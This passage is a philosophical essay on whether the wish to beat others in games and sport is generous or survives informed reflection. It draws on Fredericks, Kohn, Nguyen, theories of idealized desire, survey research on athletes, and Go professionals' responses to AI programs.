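Only Kretchmar and Dixon give much direct support to a lasting positional desire. If victory is worth possessing, or if it matters who is better, then the chess player has a reason to care about coming out ahead of her friend even after they have gone home. Kretchmar's best evidence is that athletes want to possess victories, but someone who doubts that victory is valuable could accept this. Dixon explains why a fair result is better than an unfair one if people want to know who is superior. He would need a further argument to show that being superior is good.

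Hurka supports the wish to win in a more limited way. A player who has made winning her goal loses something real if she fails, because she hasn't completed a hard task. But she could have chosen a hard task that didn't require anyone else to fail.

On Simon's account, the chess player needs her friend to play well and try hard. The same is true on Ridge's account whenever the challenge comes from another player. Her friend needs the same from her, so each has to try to win while the game lasts, but neither has to succeed. If she loses after playing the best chess of her life, she has still had what Simon thinks sport is for. Tasioulas and Gingerich don't always require an opponent, because people can play solitaire freely and for fun.

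## The moral case against wanting to beat others

Even if victory is worth something, the chess player might decide on reflection that wanting it is unkind, since she can win only if her friend loses. Fredericks has two arguments for trying to have fewer such wishes, one about the harm competition does and one about what generous people want.

### Fredericks's two arguments

In her first argument, Fredericks claims that competition and exclusionary desires, which one person can satisfy only if nobody else does, sustain each other. Schools, workplaces and sports clubs teach people to want to come first, and people who want to come first compete. She then claims that competition does a lot of harm. Her main source is Alfie Kohn's book *No Contest* (1986), but she also cites later research that links competition to cheating among students and corruption in business. Finally, she claims that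 neither the desires nor the competition is inevitable, since people who grow up differently want different things. She concludes that we should reduce both.

Her second argument appeals to what generous people want rather than to the consequences of competition. Generous people want others to have good things, whoever provides them. But someone who satisfies an exclusionary desire leaves everyone else without the thing she wanted, so Fredericks thinks such a desire is "functionally equivalent" to a desire that others go without. She applies this to chess, where wanting to win comes to much the same thing as wanting the other player to lose. Generous people generally avoid wanting others to go without, so they will generally avoid wanting to win. They also prefer more people to get what they want, and when more people want something only one of them can have, more will be disappointed.

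Fredericks calls neither argument conclusive. She doesn't want to abolish sport, because she thinks athletes could play for fun, for a personal best or to meet a fixed standard. In her view, people should give up exclusionary desires only where they can do so without losing something equally important. Someone in a fight to the death, for example, may want to win it. She accepts that some people will lose more than others by giving up such desires. She also thinks we should rarely blame people for these desires, since most have never had much chance to examine them.

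### What competition does to people

Kohn's book attacks four beliefs: that competition is an inevitable part of human nature, that it gets the best work out of people, that it is the best way to have fun, and that it builds character. In *Cooperative Games*, Kohn (2022) illustrates his case with musical chairs. Each time the music stops, one more child is out, until one winner sits in triumph while everyone else watches. In Terry Orlick's version, the adults still take away chairs, but the children try to fit everybody onto the rest. They all play to the end, when they squeeze onto the last chair, giggling.

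Kohn thinks competitive games train children to see other people as obstacles. He would rather replace the games than try to change the attitudes of millions of players. Musical chairs suits his case unusually well because the children who lose first play least, whereas in chess both players play until the end.

Experiments give some support to Kohn's claim about enjoyment. *Competitively Contingent Rewards and Intrinsic Motivation* (Vansteenkiste and Deci, 2003) describes one that Edward Deci and colleagues published in 1981. Each participant solved puzzles next to someone who secretly worked for the experimenters and was always slower. The experimenters told some participants to beat the other person, and told the rest only to solve the puzzles as quickly as they could. Both groups could see that they had been faster, but those who had been trying to win showed less intrinsic motivation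 afterwards. Researchers usually measure this by leaving people alone and timing how long they continue the activity when they could do something else.

Competing made people less interested in the puzzles even though they had won. But the experimenters measured whether people wanted to solve more puzzles alone, not whether they wanted another contest. Someone who loves tennis may not want to hit a ball against a wall. The participants also hadn't chosen to compete, whereas the two friends arrange their own game every week.

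Pressure to win and the result also affect people's interest in an activity. In a 1996 study by Johnmarshall Reeve and Deci, people who won without any pressure to win were more interested in the activity afterwards than people who had worked alone with no feedback. Winners whom the experimenters had pressured were about as interested as those who had worked alone. People who lost, even without pressure, were less interested. This is a problem for any defence of competition based only on winners, because a game between two people usually has a loser.

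Vansteenkiste and Deci looked for ways to help losers. They had people compete for three dollars, and told some of those who would lose that solving three puzzles out of four would put them ahead of 70 percent of earlier participants. All of these losers reached the standard, and they stayed more interested than losers who had not been told about it. Knowing that he played well might also keep the friend who loses at chess interested. Oddly, though, what helped the losers was learning that they had outdone most other people.

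Other results are mixed. *Negative Effects of Competition on Children's Intrinsic Motivation* describes an experiment with only 23 participants. Those who had tried to beat others were again less interested in the task afterwards than those who had tried to do well and find new ways of doing it. *The effects of informational and controlling feedback on intrinsic motivation in competition* (1986) reports no such effect. Rawsthorne and Elliot (1999) reviewed experiments on performance goals (goals of doing well compared with others). They cited five papers in which such goals had reduced people's interest and four in which they hadn't.

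The evidence is clearer on whether competition gets the best work out of people. *The competition–performance relation* (Murayama and Elliot, 2012) combined the results of earlier studies and found that competition had no noteworthy relation to how well people did. *The Influence of Impression Formation in the Relationship between Competition, Goal Orientation* (Craig, 2021) reports that the 2012 analysis used 179 studies: 65 on how competitive people were by temperament, 33 on how competitive they thought their surroundings were, and 81 on actual contests. None of the three groups showed more than a very weak relation.

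Murayama and Elliot think competition affects performance in two ways that cancel out. It improves performance by leading people to try to do better than others, but impairs it by leading them to try not to do worse. *A Meta-Analysis of Self-Reported Achievement Goals and Nonself-Report Performance*, which covers 98 papers and 33,983 people, fits this explanation. People who aimed to do well tended to perform better, whether they judged themselves by the task or against others, and people who aimed to avoid doing badly tended to perform worse. Craig's experiment, in which 150 people solved anagrams against a series of opponents, only partly reproduced Murayama and Elliot's results.

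These findings support Kohn's view that people don't need competition to do their best work. They also fit Fredericks's suggestion that Marie Curie and Jonas Salk could have achieved what they did without wanting to beat anyone. But they don't show that competition makes people less productive overall, which is one of the harms Fredericks cites from Kohn. And they suggest that the trouble comes more from the fear of doing badly than from the wish to win. People can have that fear without an exclusionary desire, since seven players out of eight can avoid coming last.

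Kohn also links competition with anxiety. In *The Opposing Processes Model of Competition*, Hangen, Elliot and Jamieson randomly assigned 115 people to compete or not while taking a risk-taking test. The competitors were more physically aroused than the others, but on average their hearts and blood vessels showed no more sign of threat, and they took no more risks.

The largest test of whether competition makes people behave worse is *Competition and moral behavior*, by Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023). They invited research teams to design experiments on the question, received 95 designs and ran 45 online with 18,123 people. In one, participants reported how many puzzles they had solved, and those in the competitive version earned a bonus if they reported more than a rival. In another, participants in groups of four either received symbolic medals for their rank in a task or got no feedback.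 They could then pay a little to increase or reduce the others' money.

On average, competition made behaviour worse by about 0.09 standard deviations, and researchers usually call even 0.2 small. If behaviour in both groups follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen competitor would behave worse than a randomly chosen non-competitor about 52 times in 100, compared with 50 if competition had no effect. Results also varied between designs far more than chance would explain. Four designs gave clear evidence that competition made people behave worse, and one gave clear evidence that it made them behave better. Huber and colleagues note that all the rivals were strangers, which may have affected how much they cared about the outcome.

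So Fredericks is right that competition can do harm, but the average effects in these experiments are small or uncertain, and they depend a lot on the setting. A chess player who knew about these results would have good reason to avoid pressuring her friend and to tell him when he had played well, but much less reason to stop wanting to win. The experimenters also varied whether people competed, not what they wanted, and Fredericks says she found no research on exclusionary desires as such.

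Moving from competition to the desire to beat others raises a further difficulty. Fredericks says exclusionary desires and competitive arrangements stand or fall together, yet she also says sport could go on without the desires. If it could, athletes might lose the wish to win and still face selection, rankings and public defeat. Kohn avoids this problem because he wants different games.

### Wanting to win and wanting him to lose

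In a game between two people, one wins exactly when the other loses, so the chess player's wish to win comes true in the same cases as a wish that her friend should lose to her. With more players, the two kinds of wish can come true in different cases. Suppose she enters a tournament with seven others and wants one particular rival not to come first. That wish comes true if anyone else comes first, even if it isn't her, but her wish to win comes true only if she comes first.

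The wishes differ even when there are only two players. Suppose her friend plays a stranger on Thursday and loses badly. If she had simply wanted him to lose on Tuesday, we might expect her to enjoy the news, but she is more likely to feel sorry for him. Fredericks could answer that on Tuesday she wanted him to lose to her. That is true, but it means she wanted to beat him, and it is no longer obvious that she wanted him to go without something good.

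Another defence is that the chess player foresees her friend's loss without wanting it, much as a dentist foresees a patient's pain. This works better for his disappointment than for the loss itself, where it doesn't work well. A dentist would happily switch to a painless method, but the chess player cannot win without defeating her friend, so she has to aim at checkmating him. She can do that while merely foreseeing that he will go home annoyed, and she would cheer him up with a kind word about his opening if she could.

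Fredericks's account of desire gives her a reason to take this difference seriously. She thinks that some of the descriptions under which people want things are morally better than others. One parent may want to stop smoking to keep her teeth white, and another to protect her children from the smoke. Fredericks thinks the second desire is better. If she is right, two desires can be satisfied in exactly the same circumstances and still differ morally. So the fact that one player wins exactly when the other loses can't show on its own that the wish to win is ungenerous. Fredericks may accept this, since she says only that this fact should give us pause.

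She also assumes that the loser misses out on something good. If winning has little value in itself, the chess player takes little from her friend by beating him. If it has a lot, she takes more from him, but she also has a better reason to want to win.

Fredericks doubts that people can be generous with their time and money and still be as competitive as they like over a board. She thinks a person who is generous in more areas of life is more generous, and that research on competition gives us reason to distrust common sense about games. But caring less about winning may not be generous in a game. Kohn himself says that parents who let a child win are being patronizing, and that the child eventually notices. He would have them play a cooperative game instead. The chess player's friend, however, has come to play chess, and is unlikely to be grateful if she loses interest in the result.

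Counting desires doesn't clearly favour Fredericks either. Suppose two friends each want a good game and also want to win. If the game is good and one of them wins, three of their four desires are satisfied. If neither wanted to win and the game became dull as a result, they would have two unsatisfied desires instead of one.

### Whether tennis needs the wish to win

Runners could easily do what Fredericks suggests, because a clock gives each of them a time. Tennis has no equivalent measure, since a player can count her double faults, but whether a shot was good enough depends largely on whether her opponent could return it. Two people who didn't want to win could still rally for as long as possible, and they might enjoy it, but they wouldn't be playing a match. Once they start aiming where the other can't reach, each is trying to win points that the other will lose.

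Fredericks could say that the tennis players are trying to win only because the game is more fun that way. They would then be striving players, and her argument seems to give little reason to criticize their wish to win. She discusses a presidential candidate who wants to win because it would be best for everyone. She thinks he wants the presidency only as a means, and that what he really wants isn't exclusionary. Even if someone insisted on calling his desire exclusionary, she wouldn't criticize it, because he couldn't give it up without losing something at least as important.

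The tennis player can have the good match she is after even if she loses, provided she wants to win, whereas the candidate has to win to bring about the good he is after. But her desire to win is still exclusionary while she plays. Fredericks's rule would let her keep that desire if a good match is worth at least as much as the generosity she gives up by having it. That seems likely when both people have chosen to play.

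### Opposition as a gift

Nguyen and Zagal (2016), in *Good Violence, Bad Violence*, consider a harsher charge than Fredericks's. If violence includes any attempt to frustrate another person's will, then trying to beat someone at chess is violent. They call this "mere violence", and distinguish it from attacks on things people need for all their plans, such as their bodies. A player who loses at chess has to give up her plan to win that game, but her marriage and career are unharmed. Still, if frustrating another person's will is wrong, it remains wrong when the stakes are low, though less so.

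The philosopher Steven Weimer thinks consent changes this. Two boxers each want a chance to use their skills, so each agrees to be the other's opponent. On this view, a boxer who then throws a punch is doing something good, and not just permissible, by keeping his promise. Weimer also thinks the agreement outweighs the aim of promoting excellence. Nguyen gives the example of someone who has promised to collect a friend from the airport, and who can't stay at home to study mathematics just because that would develop his mind more.

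Nguyen doubts that consent is enough, and gives two cases. In one, an expert martial artist looks for cocky beginners, gets them to agree to a fight he knows they won't enjoy, and then crushes and humiliates them. In the other, Nguyen imagines being angry with his wife and suggesting a game of Diplomacy, in which players lie to and betray one another. She has never played it, and he expects her to hate it. He warns her that she might, guessing that she will be too stubborn to refuse, and she is miserable for the rest of the night. The opponents in both cases consent and nobody breaks a rule, but the martial artist and the husband both behave badly.

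Weimer could reply that a person can keep an agreement faithfully and still have been wrong to propose it. That would explain what is wrong with the husband's suggestion while still allowing him to lie about where his armies are going once the game has begun. Nguyen himself thinks consent is probably the right test for physical injury, for instance when a boxer wants to sue over a broken nose. But even if Weimer can explain both cases, he doesn't answer Fredericks. The friend's consent shows that the chess player doesn't wrong him by trying to win, but a generous person might still not want to.

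Nguyen's own view is a better answer to her. Someone who plays for the struggle wants obstacles, and an opponent who tries hard to win provides them. If the chess player and her friend both play for the struggle, each helps the other by trying to win. When she defends well against his attack, she frustrates his plan to win but gives him the obstacle he wants. Nguyen and Zagal point out that a player would be disappointed to learn that her spouse had bribed her opponent to go easy on her.

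This works only if the game turns resistance into something the other player can enjoy. Nguyen imagines a contest in which two people insult each other until one of them cries. Both might agree to it if they were drunk enough, but the insults wouldn't give either of them an interesting problem to solve. Diplomacy is better designed, and some people love it, but it didn't suit his wife. Even in a good game, the move that best helps a player win may not be the one that best challenges the opponent. Nguyen and Zagal describe an ideal in which these are always the same move. Chess often falls short of it, for example when a player who is far ahead wins by trading off the remaining pieces.

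The players' skills also have to be close enough. If one of two friends in a boxing match turns out to be much better, Nguyen thinks he has the right to carry on, but that it would be kinder to stop and do something else. Someone four feet tall spending an afternoon with Michael Jordan should suggest darts rather than basketball. Nguyen and Zagal also discuss players who lower their online chess ranking to pass as novices. These players deceive their opponents about what they are agreeing to, and then give them a game that is hardly a struggle.

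Friends can choose a game that suits them both, but strangers usually depend on clubs, leagues and websites to find them a suitable opponent. The people who run these organizations are therefore partly responsible for a good contest. They usually match players by rating, even though some players seem to stop playing to protect theirs.

Nguyen doesn't require both players to have good intentions. More than once, when a rude and aggressive guest was ruining an evening at his house, he brought out a board game. The guest gleefully tried to destroy everyone, and the others began to enjoy themselves because his hostility had become a problem for them to solve. A competitive person can therefore benefit people he has no wish to benefit. That doesn't make him generous, so a defender of the wish to win can't point only to its good effects. The chess player, by contrast, is generous because she chose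 a game her friend likes, would change it if he stopped enjoying it, and tries to win partly because he would be bored if she didn't. This is true even though she isn't thinking about his enjoyment while she works out how to trap his queen.

Nguyen accepts that many players want to keep their victories, and he thinks competition between them can't become fully cooperative. If the chess player still wants on Wednesday to be better than her friend, he gains nothing from her wish once they have put the board away. As a graduate student, Fredericks similarly wanted to finish her PhD faster than her peers. She thought this wish was fairly stupid but couldn't will it away, and it is hard to see what her peers could have gained from it.

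## Whether the wish to win would survive informed reflection

After reflecting, Fredericks still wished to finish her PhD before her peers, but she would rather not have had that wish. Philosophers have proposed several tests of whether a desire survives reflection, and the wish to win does better on some than on others.

### Persisting, being endorsed and being shared

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt counts a desire as rational if it would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy, and irrational if it would fade. In this process, a person calls the relevant facts to mind repeatedly, vividly and at the right moments, while nobody tries to talk her into anything. For example, a man who has feared all dogs since one bit him might lose the fear by dwelling on how rarely dogs bite.

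Allan Gibbard objected in *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) that vividly imagining facts can end a desire that has nothing wrong with it. Someone who kept picturing his companions' digestive systems at work would soon lose his wish to dine with them, but this gives him no reason to avoid eating with them. The chess player might likewise stop wanting to win if she pictured her friend's disappointed face before every move. That would perhaps show little more than how unpleasant the picture is.

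In "Facts and Values" (1986), Peter Railton tests a desire by what a person would want herself to want if she considered her actual situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning. Elsewhere he gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids, whatever the informed Lonnie wanted to drink himself.

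Complete knowledge would spoil games, so it matters whether we ask what a fully informed person would want for herself or what she would want for her less informed self. Someone who knew everything about next Tuesday's game would know the best move in every position, and would have no more reason to play than an adult has to play noughts and crosses alone. She would lose her own wish to win, but this would not show that the wish was a mistake. She could still want her less informed self to play and try to win.

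Harry Frankfurt argues in "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971) that people have desires about their own desires. An addict, for example, may hate his craving or be happy with it. Frankfurt also describes a doctor who wants to feel a craving for a drug so that he can understand his patients, but doesn't want to take the drug. So wanting to have a desire is different from wanting to act on it. A striving player wants both to have the wish to win and to act on it for as long as the game lasts. But Frankfurt's test doesn't require a person to be informed, so she may be content with a desire only because she doesn't know what it will lead to.

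A desire can persist without the person endorsing it. Fredericks, a vegetarian, sometimes learns that a dish she likes the smell of contains meat. Whether or not she still wants to eat it, she no longer thinks she should. Conversely, a retired player may wish he still cared about the club championship and find that he can't.

Yudkowsky's proposal combines several of these tests. He considers what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had "grown up farther together". Each person also has a say in which of her desires count. He adds three rough measures of how far to trust the result. *Spread* is how unpredictable it is. *Muddle* is how far it contradicts itself, as when someone wouldn't want a banana if he had one but would complain if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is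 now.

Yudkowsky also wants different people's wishes to cohere, meaning that they support one another. Strength and clarity matter as well as numbers, so a strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent. Step 4 of the argument, that some positional desires survive informed reflection, doesn't need this kind of agreement, since a taste for vanilla isn't a mistake just because other well-informed people would still choose pistachio. Agreement about winning is also peculiar, because two people who want the same title have the same kind of wish but can't both get what they want, though they might still agree that there should be a title to play for.

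### Three players

Suppose Ruth plays tennis on Saturday mornings. She runs for every ball and argues about line calls, but by supper she has forgotten the score. Irina is a young chess professional who wants to be the best player in the world. Colin plays squash at his club and needs to win to think well of himself. After a defeat he feels worthless for days.

The facts are unlikely to undermine Ruth's wish to win. She already knows that someone must lose, and her opponent comes back every week. She also knows that the pleasure of winning is gone by supper. Between matches she has no wish to win for Brandt's therapy to work on, but she can go over these facts as vividly as she likes and still be willing to let the wish return on Saturday. A fully informed adviser would want her to have it, because the tennis would be worse without it. She is glad to have it and to act on it while she is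 on court. Explaining all this to her would take about a minute, so she is not far from being fully informed. If she learned that her opponent went home and cried, she might look for another opponent or another game, but she would have no reason to stop wanting to win at tennis.

Colin's wish rests partly on a belief that losing makes him a lesser person. He doesn't believe this about the people he beats, and his friends don't believe it about him. Winning relieves him only until the next match. Brandt thought that childhood deprivation can make people overvalue things later, and that his therapy would correct this. It might work on Colin, but a person can know all the facts about himself and still feel worthless. If the facts didn't change Colin's feeling, Brandt would have to call his wish rational, which seems wrong. The other tests handle this case better, because Colin wishes he didn't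 need to win, and anyone who knew him thoroughly would wish it for him too.

Yudkowsky discusses a darker case with the same structure. Fred has decided to kill Steve, and says it is because Steve hurts people. In fact he hates Steve, though he believes that hatred is never a reason to kill and hopes to outgrow it. If he hated Steve less, the plan would horrify him, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the killing as part of what Fred wants on reflection. Similarly, Colin may say that he just loves squash. To test this, we would have to imagine him without his need for reassurance and ask whether he would still want to win. He might, in the way that Ruth does. Reflection would then have replaced one wish to win with another, though his squash might look much the same to spectators.

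Irina's case is harder to judge, because her wish doesn't depend on any obvious mistake. She knows that nearly everyone who wants to be the best in the world fails, and she wants it anyway. Brandt's therapy might well leave her wish unchanged. But Railton's adviser would know how her career would turn out. The adviser might want her to go on wanting it if she would become world champion and be glad of it. If she would only reach fortieth place after twenty years, the adviser would have to decide whether the wish had been good for her in other ways, for instance by giving her twenty years of absorbing chess.

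If a hundred young players all want to be the best in the world, at most a few can succeed. A fully informed adviser to any of the others would know that the player will fail, so the wish would survive informed reflection only if it was worth having even unfulfilled. A hundred people who want to learn Mandarin don't face this problem, because all of them could learn it.

### Winning for two minutes

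The golfer Scottie Scheffler has already had the kind of success Irina wants. In July 2025, when he was ranked first in the world, a reporter at the Open Championship asked him about his longest celebration. According to ASAP Sports' *The 153rd Open Press Conference* (2025), Scheffler replied that he had worked his whole life to win the Byron Nelson, his home tournament. He won it, hugged his family, and then it was "okay, what are we going to eat for dinner?" He said he asked himself every day why he wanted to win so badly when a win would be "awesome for two minutes". He also said that he hated losing, loved practising, and would stop playing professionally if golf ever harmed his family life.

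He won five days later. In ASAP Sports' *The 153rd Open* (2025), he complained that people had cut a five-minute answer down to three words. He said he was grateful and happy, but that winning still didn't fulfil the deepest desires of his heart.

This is much better evidence about the fading of pleasure than asking someone to imagine it. By winning so often, Scheffler has faced the facts about as vividly and repeatedly as Brandt could ask, yet his wish to win persisted. A year later, in Golf Today's *Scottie Scheffler Press Conference ahead of The Open* (2026), he said that finishing second at a recent tournament had hurt more than missing the cut at another. He also said "it would almost be easier if I didn't want to win this badly".

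It is less clear whether he endorses the wish. He finds it a burden, but he expects that after he retires he will miss the nerves that come with it, including the mornings when he can't eat breakfast. He calls the chase part of the fun. In Yudkowsky's terms, his wish looks somewhat muddled, since he hates to lose but, when he wins, wonders what the point was.

Scheffler's account of what he wants also shifts. Before the 2025 Open he wondered why he wanted to win it so badly, and after winning he said that winning championships didn't motivate him. He may have been speaking loosely, but Fredericks points out that people are often unaware of the description under which they want something. A guest with a good feel for social situations may want to leave a party without realizing that she wants to get out before a quarrel starts. Scheffler may want to win, or he may want to get the most out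 of himself in a contest that only counts if he is trying to win, and he may not be able to tell which.

Because the pleasure of winning fades, winning is a poor means to lasting happiness, and Scheffler warns people not to look for their satisfaction there. But someone who wants to win for its own sake can still want it, just as people can want a good dinner even though it will be short. Irina might listen to Scheffler, stop believing that the title would make her happy, and still want it.

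Still, remarks at a press conference fall well short of informed reflection. Scheffler later attributed some of his to end-of-season tiredness and to answering the same questions every week. He also plays for a living. And golfers who made the same discovery and lost their wish to win are unlikely to be interviewed as the favourite for a major championship, so we hear mostly from those who still want to win.

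### Whether athletes would die to win

Stories about athletes who would give their lives for victory seem to show that the wish to win can overpower everything else. The best known comes from the physician Bob Goldman. Moston, Hutchinson and Engelberg (2017), in *Dying to Win?*, traced it to a poll by another doctor, Gabe Mirkin, who reported in 1978 that more than half of the top runners he asked would take a pill that would make them Olympic champions and kill them within a year. Goldman then asked 198 athletes, mostly weightlifters and field competitors, whether they would take a magic drug that would let them win every competition for five years and then kill them. He reported in 1984 that 103 of them, or 52 percent, said yes.

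Neither doctor described how he chose the athletes or conducted the poll. Later writers added their own details. *Sports Illustrated* reported in 1997 that Goldman had repeated the survey every two years since 1982, and that his athletes included swimmers and sprinters. Moston and colleagues found no support for either claim in Goldman's books, but scientific papers kept repeating the story.

When other researchers asked the question, hardly anyone accepted the offer. Connor and Mazanov (2009), in *Would you dope?*, telephoned 250 people in Sydney and asked whether they would take an Olympic gold medal followed by death in five years. Two said yes. That may be only because most people in Sydney don't want a gold medal, but Connor, Woolf and Mazanov, in *Would they dope?*, put much the same offer to 212 athletes at a track and field meeting in Canada, and again only two accepted. Dyer and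 Richardson (2026), in *Dying to be successful?*, tried eight versions on 366 cyclists who race online, and no more than 2.8 percent accepted any one version.

Goldman offered five years of winning everything, while Connor and colleagues offered one medal, but this difference is unlikely to explain a fall from 52 percent to 1 percent. Attitudes to doping had also hardened in the meantime, and athletes may have become less willing to admit to being tempted.

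Athletes respond differently when the risk of death is smaller. In *Trading Health Risks for Glory*, González, Johnson and colleagues (2018) surveyed 2,888 American athletes about a drug that would win them Olympic gold but might kill them. They estimated the risk of death at which an athlete would be as likely to accept the drug as to refuse it. This averaged between 7 and 14 percent, depending on the athletes' rank and sport, which is about the risk patients accept for life-changing treatments. Elite athletes were generally the most willing to take the risk. So many of these athletes have a very strong wish to win, though it is much weaker than in Goldman's version.

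None of these surveys tests whether the wish would survive reflection. They measure how strong it is, and a person can refuse to die for something, such as her garden, that she would still want after any amount of thought. Saying yes to a stranger's question also commits an athlete to nothing, and the athletes in Canada, who answered yes or no for a bottle of Gatorade, had little reason to think hard.

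The Canadian results do give some evidence of what the athletes wanted. When the drug was illegal but harmless, 25 of the 212 said they would take it. When it was legal but deadly, 13 said they would, and none of those 13 would take the harmless illegal one. They seem to have minded cheating more than dying. Perhaps they hadn't thought about dying, or they wanted a real win and, like Suits, didn't think cheating could get them one.

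Interviews come a little closer to reflection. *The Goldman Dilemma is dead* (2016) reports on 30 elite athletes who discussed the question with researchers. The athletes found the bargain implausible, partly because they also hoped to marry and have children. According to Adelphi University's account of the same interviews, they valued the slow, hard work of becoming elite as much as being elite, and a pill would have undermined that work. If that is right, some of them turned down the pill because they wanted to win through that work. Thinking about the rest of their lives led them to weigh victory against other things they wanted, but it doesn't seem to have removed their wish to win.

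### When machines play better

Until 2016 the best Go players in the world were people. *Is AI Making Mastery Obsolete?* reports that Lee Sedol, one of the greatest, predicted he would beat Google DeepMind's program, AlphaGo. He won one game out of five, and later attributed that win to a bug. When he retired, CNN (2019) quoted him as saying that he wouldn't be at the top even if he became number one, because "there is an entity that cannot be defeated".

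Lee seems to have wanted to be the best there was, and beating every other person could no longer make him that. But he has given other reasons. Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol* reports that he told the *New York Times* in 2024 that he had stopped enjoying the game, and that people's awe of creativity and originality had largely vanished since AI arrived. Yeon (2026), in *A Go Life Shaken by AlphaGo*, likewise says that AI influenced his decision by changing what it meant to be a professional. An artist who never wanted to outrank anyone could feel the same loss.

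Other professionals kept playing. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, lost the first game of a three-game match against the program KataGo, as Lee Bok-jin (2026) reported in *Ten Years After Lee Sedol*. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* reports that a person has won a series against a strong program. How much that proves depends on the terms, because the weaker side in Go often gets extra stones at the start. In September 2026 Lee Sedol compared the gap in skill between Shin and himself to the distance between heaven and earth. He added, according to Jang (2026) in *After AlphaGo*, that Go has shown how quickly people improve as they come to understand AI and learn from it. So people lost first place to the machines but also learned from them to play better than anyone had before. Compared with 2015, this is better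 for someone who wanted to play superbly but worse for someone who wanted nobody to be stronger.

Chess players learned the same thing much earlier, when the computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Two decades later, Anderson and Green could still draw on millions of games between people, and people still compete for a world championship that no program may enter. Chess players can hardly be unaware that computers play better, since a program on a phone can beat them, so the wish to beat other people at chess has survived at least that much information. This isn't evidence that players have reflected deeply, because people can keep up a habit without thinking about it, and nobody knows how many strong players gave up.

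Irina has to decide what she means by "the best player in the world". If she means the best player of any kind, she wants something she can't have, and she should at least realise this on reflection. If she means the best human player, the machines don't stand in her way, just as motorcycles don't stop anybody from being the fastest woman over 100 metres. People have always drawn such lines, even if leaving out the machines might seem arbitrary. Boxers have weight classes, and nobody thinks less of a flyweight champion because a heavyweight could beat her. However, Lee's case suggests that a person can't always switch from one goal to the other just by seeing that it would be convenient.

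### Humble origins

Suppose Irina finds out where her wish to win at chess came from. At six she wanted to win because her father praised her when she did, and being good at chess later got her noticed at school. She also reads that people may care about rank because ancestors who cared about it left more descendants. She may wonder whether the wish is really hers, or whether it was ever about chess.

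Many loves have no better origin. A man may have started reading poetry to impress a girl in his class and still be reading it forty years after she moved away. Two people may have married because an office manager seated them next to each other. Natural selection presumably explains much of why parents love their children. Few people think that learning these things should make the man give up poetry or the parents love their children less.

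Fredericks argues from origins more carefully. She says that even if evolution has disposed people to want to beat one another, the disposition may be a by-product that never benefited anyone, or it may have helped our ancestors but no longer help us. This shows that people needn't treat their wish to win as fixed, but it leaves open whether they should want to change it.

The origins of a wish to win matter if the wish still depends on them. If Irina plays for her father's praise, but he stopped following chess years ago, her wish rests on a mistake and should weaken once she realizes this. If it does, she wanted to win only as a means to his praise. If she still wants to win, the praise explains how she came to have the wish but no longer supports it.

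Learning where a feeling came from can also weaken it as evidence. Irina may think that being the best must matter in itself because it feels so important to her. Sharon Street argued in "A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value" (2006) that if natural selection shaped our evaluative attitudes without regard to any independent truth about value, a match between them and that truth would be a remarkable coincidence. If so, Irina's feeling isn't much evidence, since she would probably have it whether or not being the best mattered in itself.

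The same reasoning applies to a parent's feeling that her child matters, so it may prove too much. But a parent has more than the feeling to go on, because the child can be happy or miserable whatever the parent feels. Ruth can likewise point to a morning that two people enjoyed, and Irina to the difficulty and beauty of the chess. Irina has much less to point to in support of being ranked above everybody else, as opposed to playing as well as she can, so there she relies more on the feeling. Doubts about the feeling's origins therefore count most against the wish for rank as such. They don't refute it, because Irina could want to be first without believing that being first has any value apart from her wanting it.

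### Whether anyone could reflect that well

The tests so far rest on the assumption that a person could in principle take in everything relevant and then say what she wanted. David Sobel doubted this in "Full Information Accounts of Well-Being" (1994). To compare two lives properly, the informed adviser has to know what each is like from the inside, but knowing one can make it impossible to know the other. His example is the life of an Amish person who has no idea what else society could offer her. Someone who has already lived several of the alternatives can't find out what that life is like.

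Irina's adviser would need to know what it is like to be world champion and what it is like to be a doctor who plays on Sundays and has never wanted more from chess. Somebody who remembered the championship couldn't enjoy the Sunday games in quite the way the doctor does. Sobel considers letting the adviser forget each life before trying the next, then recover all the memories at the end. But the adviser would then have to rank the lives from a single outlook, when the champion and the doctor have different outlooks and may each pity the other.

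Connie Rosati's "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good" (1995) makes the related point that any adviser has a temperament, which affects which facts strike her and how strongly. A fiery adviser will feel the thrill of the final more than the years of lost sleep, while a placid one will feel the lost sleep more. If we try to remove her temperament, it is hard to see why she would prefer anything. And if the adviser has become someone very unlike Irina, Irina may reasonably wonder why she should follow the advice.

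These objections are serious when the choice is between whole lives, but they matter less for Ruth, who only has to decide about Saturday mornings. She remembers matches where she cared about winning and a few where she couldn't be bothered, so she can compare them without a godlike viewpoint, and she prefers the first kind.

The result of reflection may also depend on the order in which a person considers things. Suppose Irina spends a year thinking about her ambition. She might begin with Fredericks's paper and a long talk with a rival who gave up chess in despair, and only later spend time with players who love the struggle, or she might do the reverse. She would know the same facts by the end of the year either way, yet she might have dropped the wish in one case and strengthened it in the other. Yudkowsky would call this spread, and his proposal leaves matters open where the result is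 unpredictable. That is sensible, but it means there may be no fact about whether Irina's wish survives.

Joe Carlsmith, in *On the limits of idealized values*, treats this indeterminacy as one of three problems for the view that what people should value depends on what idealized versions of them would value. Another is circularity. Someone has to decide what counts as an improvement in a person's thinking, and if her idealized self decides, we need to know who that is before we can idealize her. Yudkowsky's condition that people's wishes should be extrapolated as they would wish seems to face the same problem. Carlsmith had more or less accepted the view, but he concludes that without strong assumptions about how reflection would turn out, it can't provide the authoritative standard that some people hope for.

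He thinks two fairly ordinary points remain. Someone who values a thing can be wrong about how to get it, and people can decide how much authority to give to one way of thinking things over. The first point applies to the friend who wins with a chess program's help when he wanted to beat his opponent himself. It probably also applies to much of Colin's trouble, because winning at squash is a poor way to get the self-respect he wants. It doesn't count against Ruth's wish to win, because her tennis depends on that wish and no way of thinking that she would recognize as an improvement gives her a reason to drop it.

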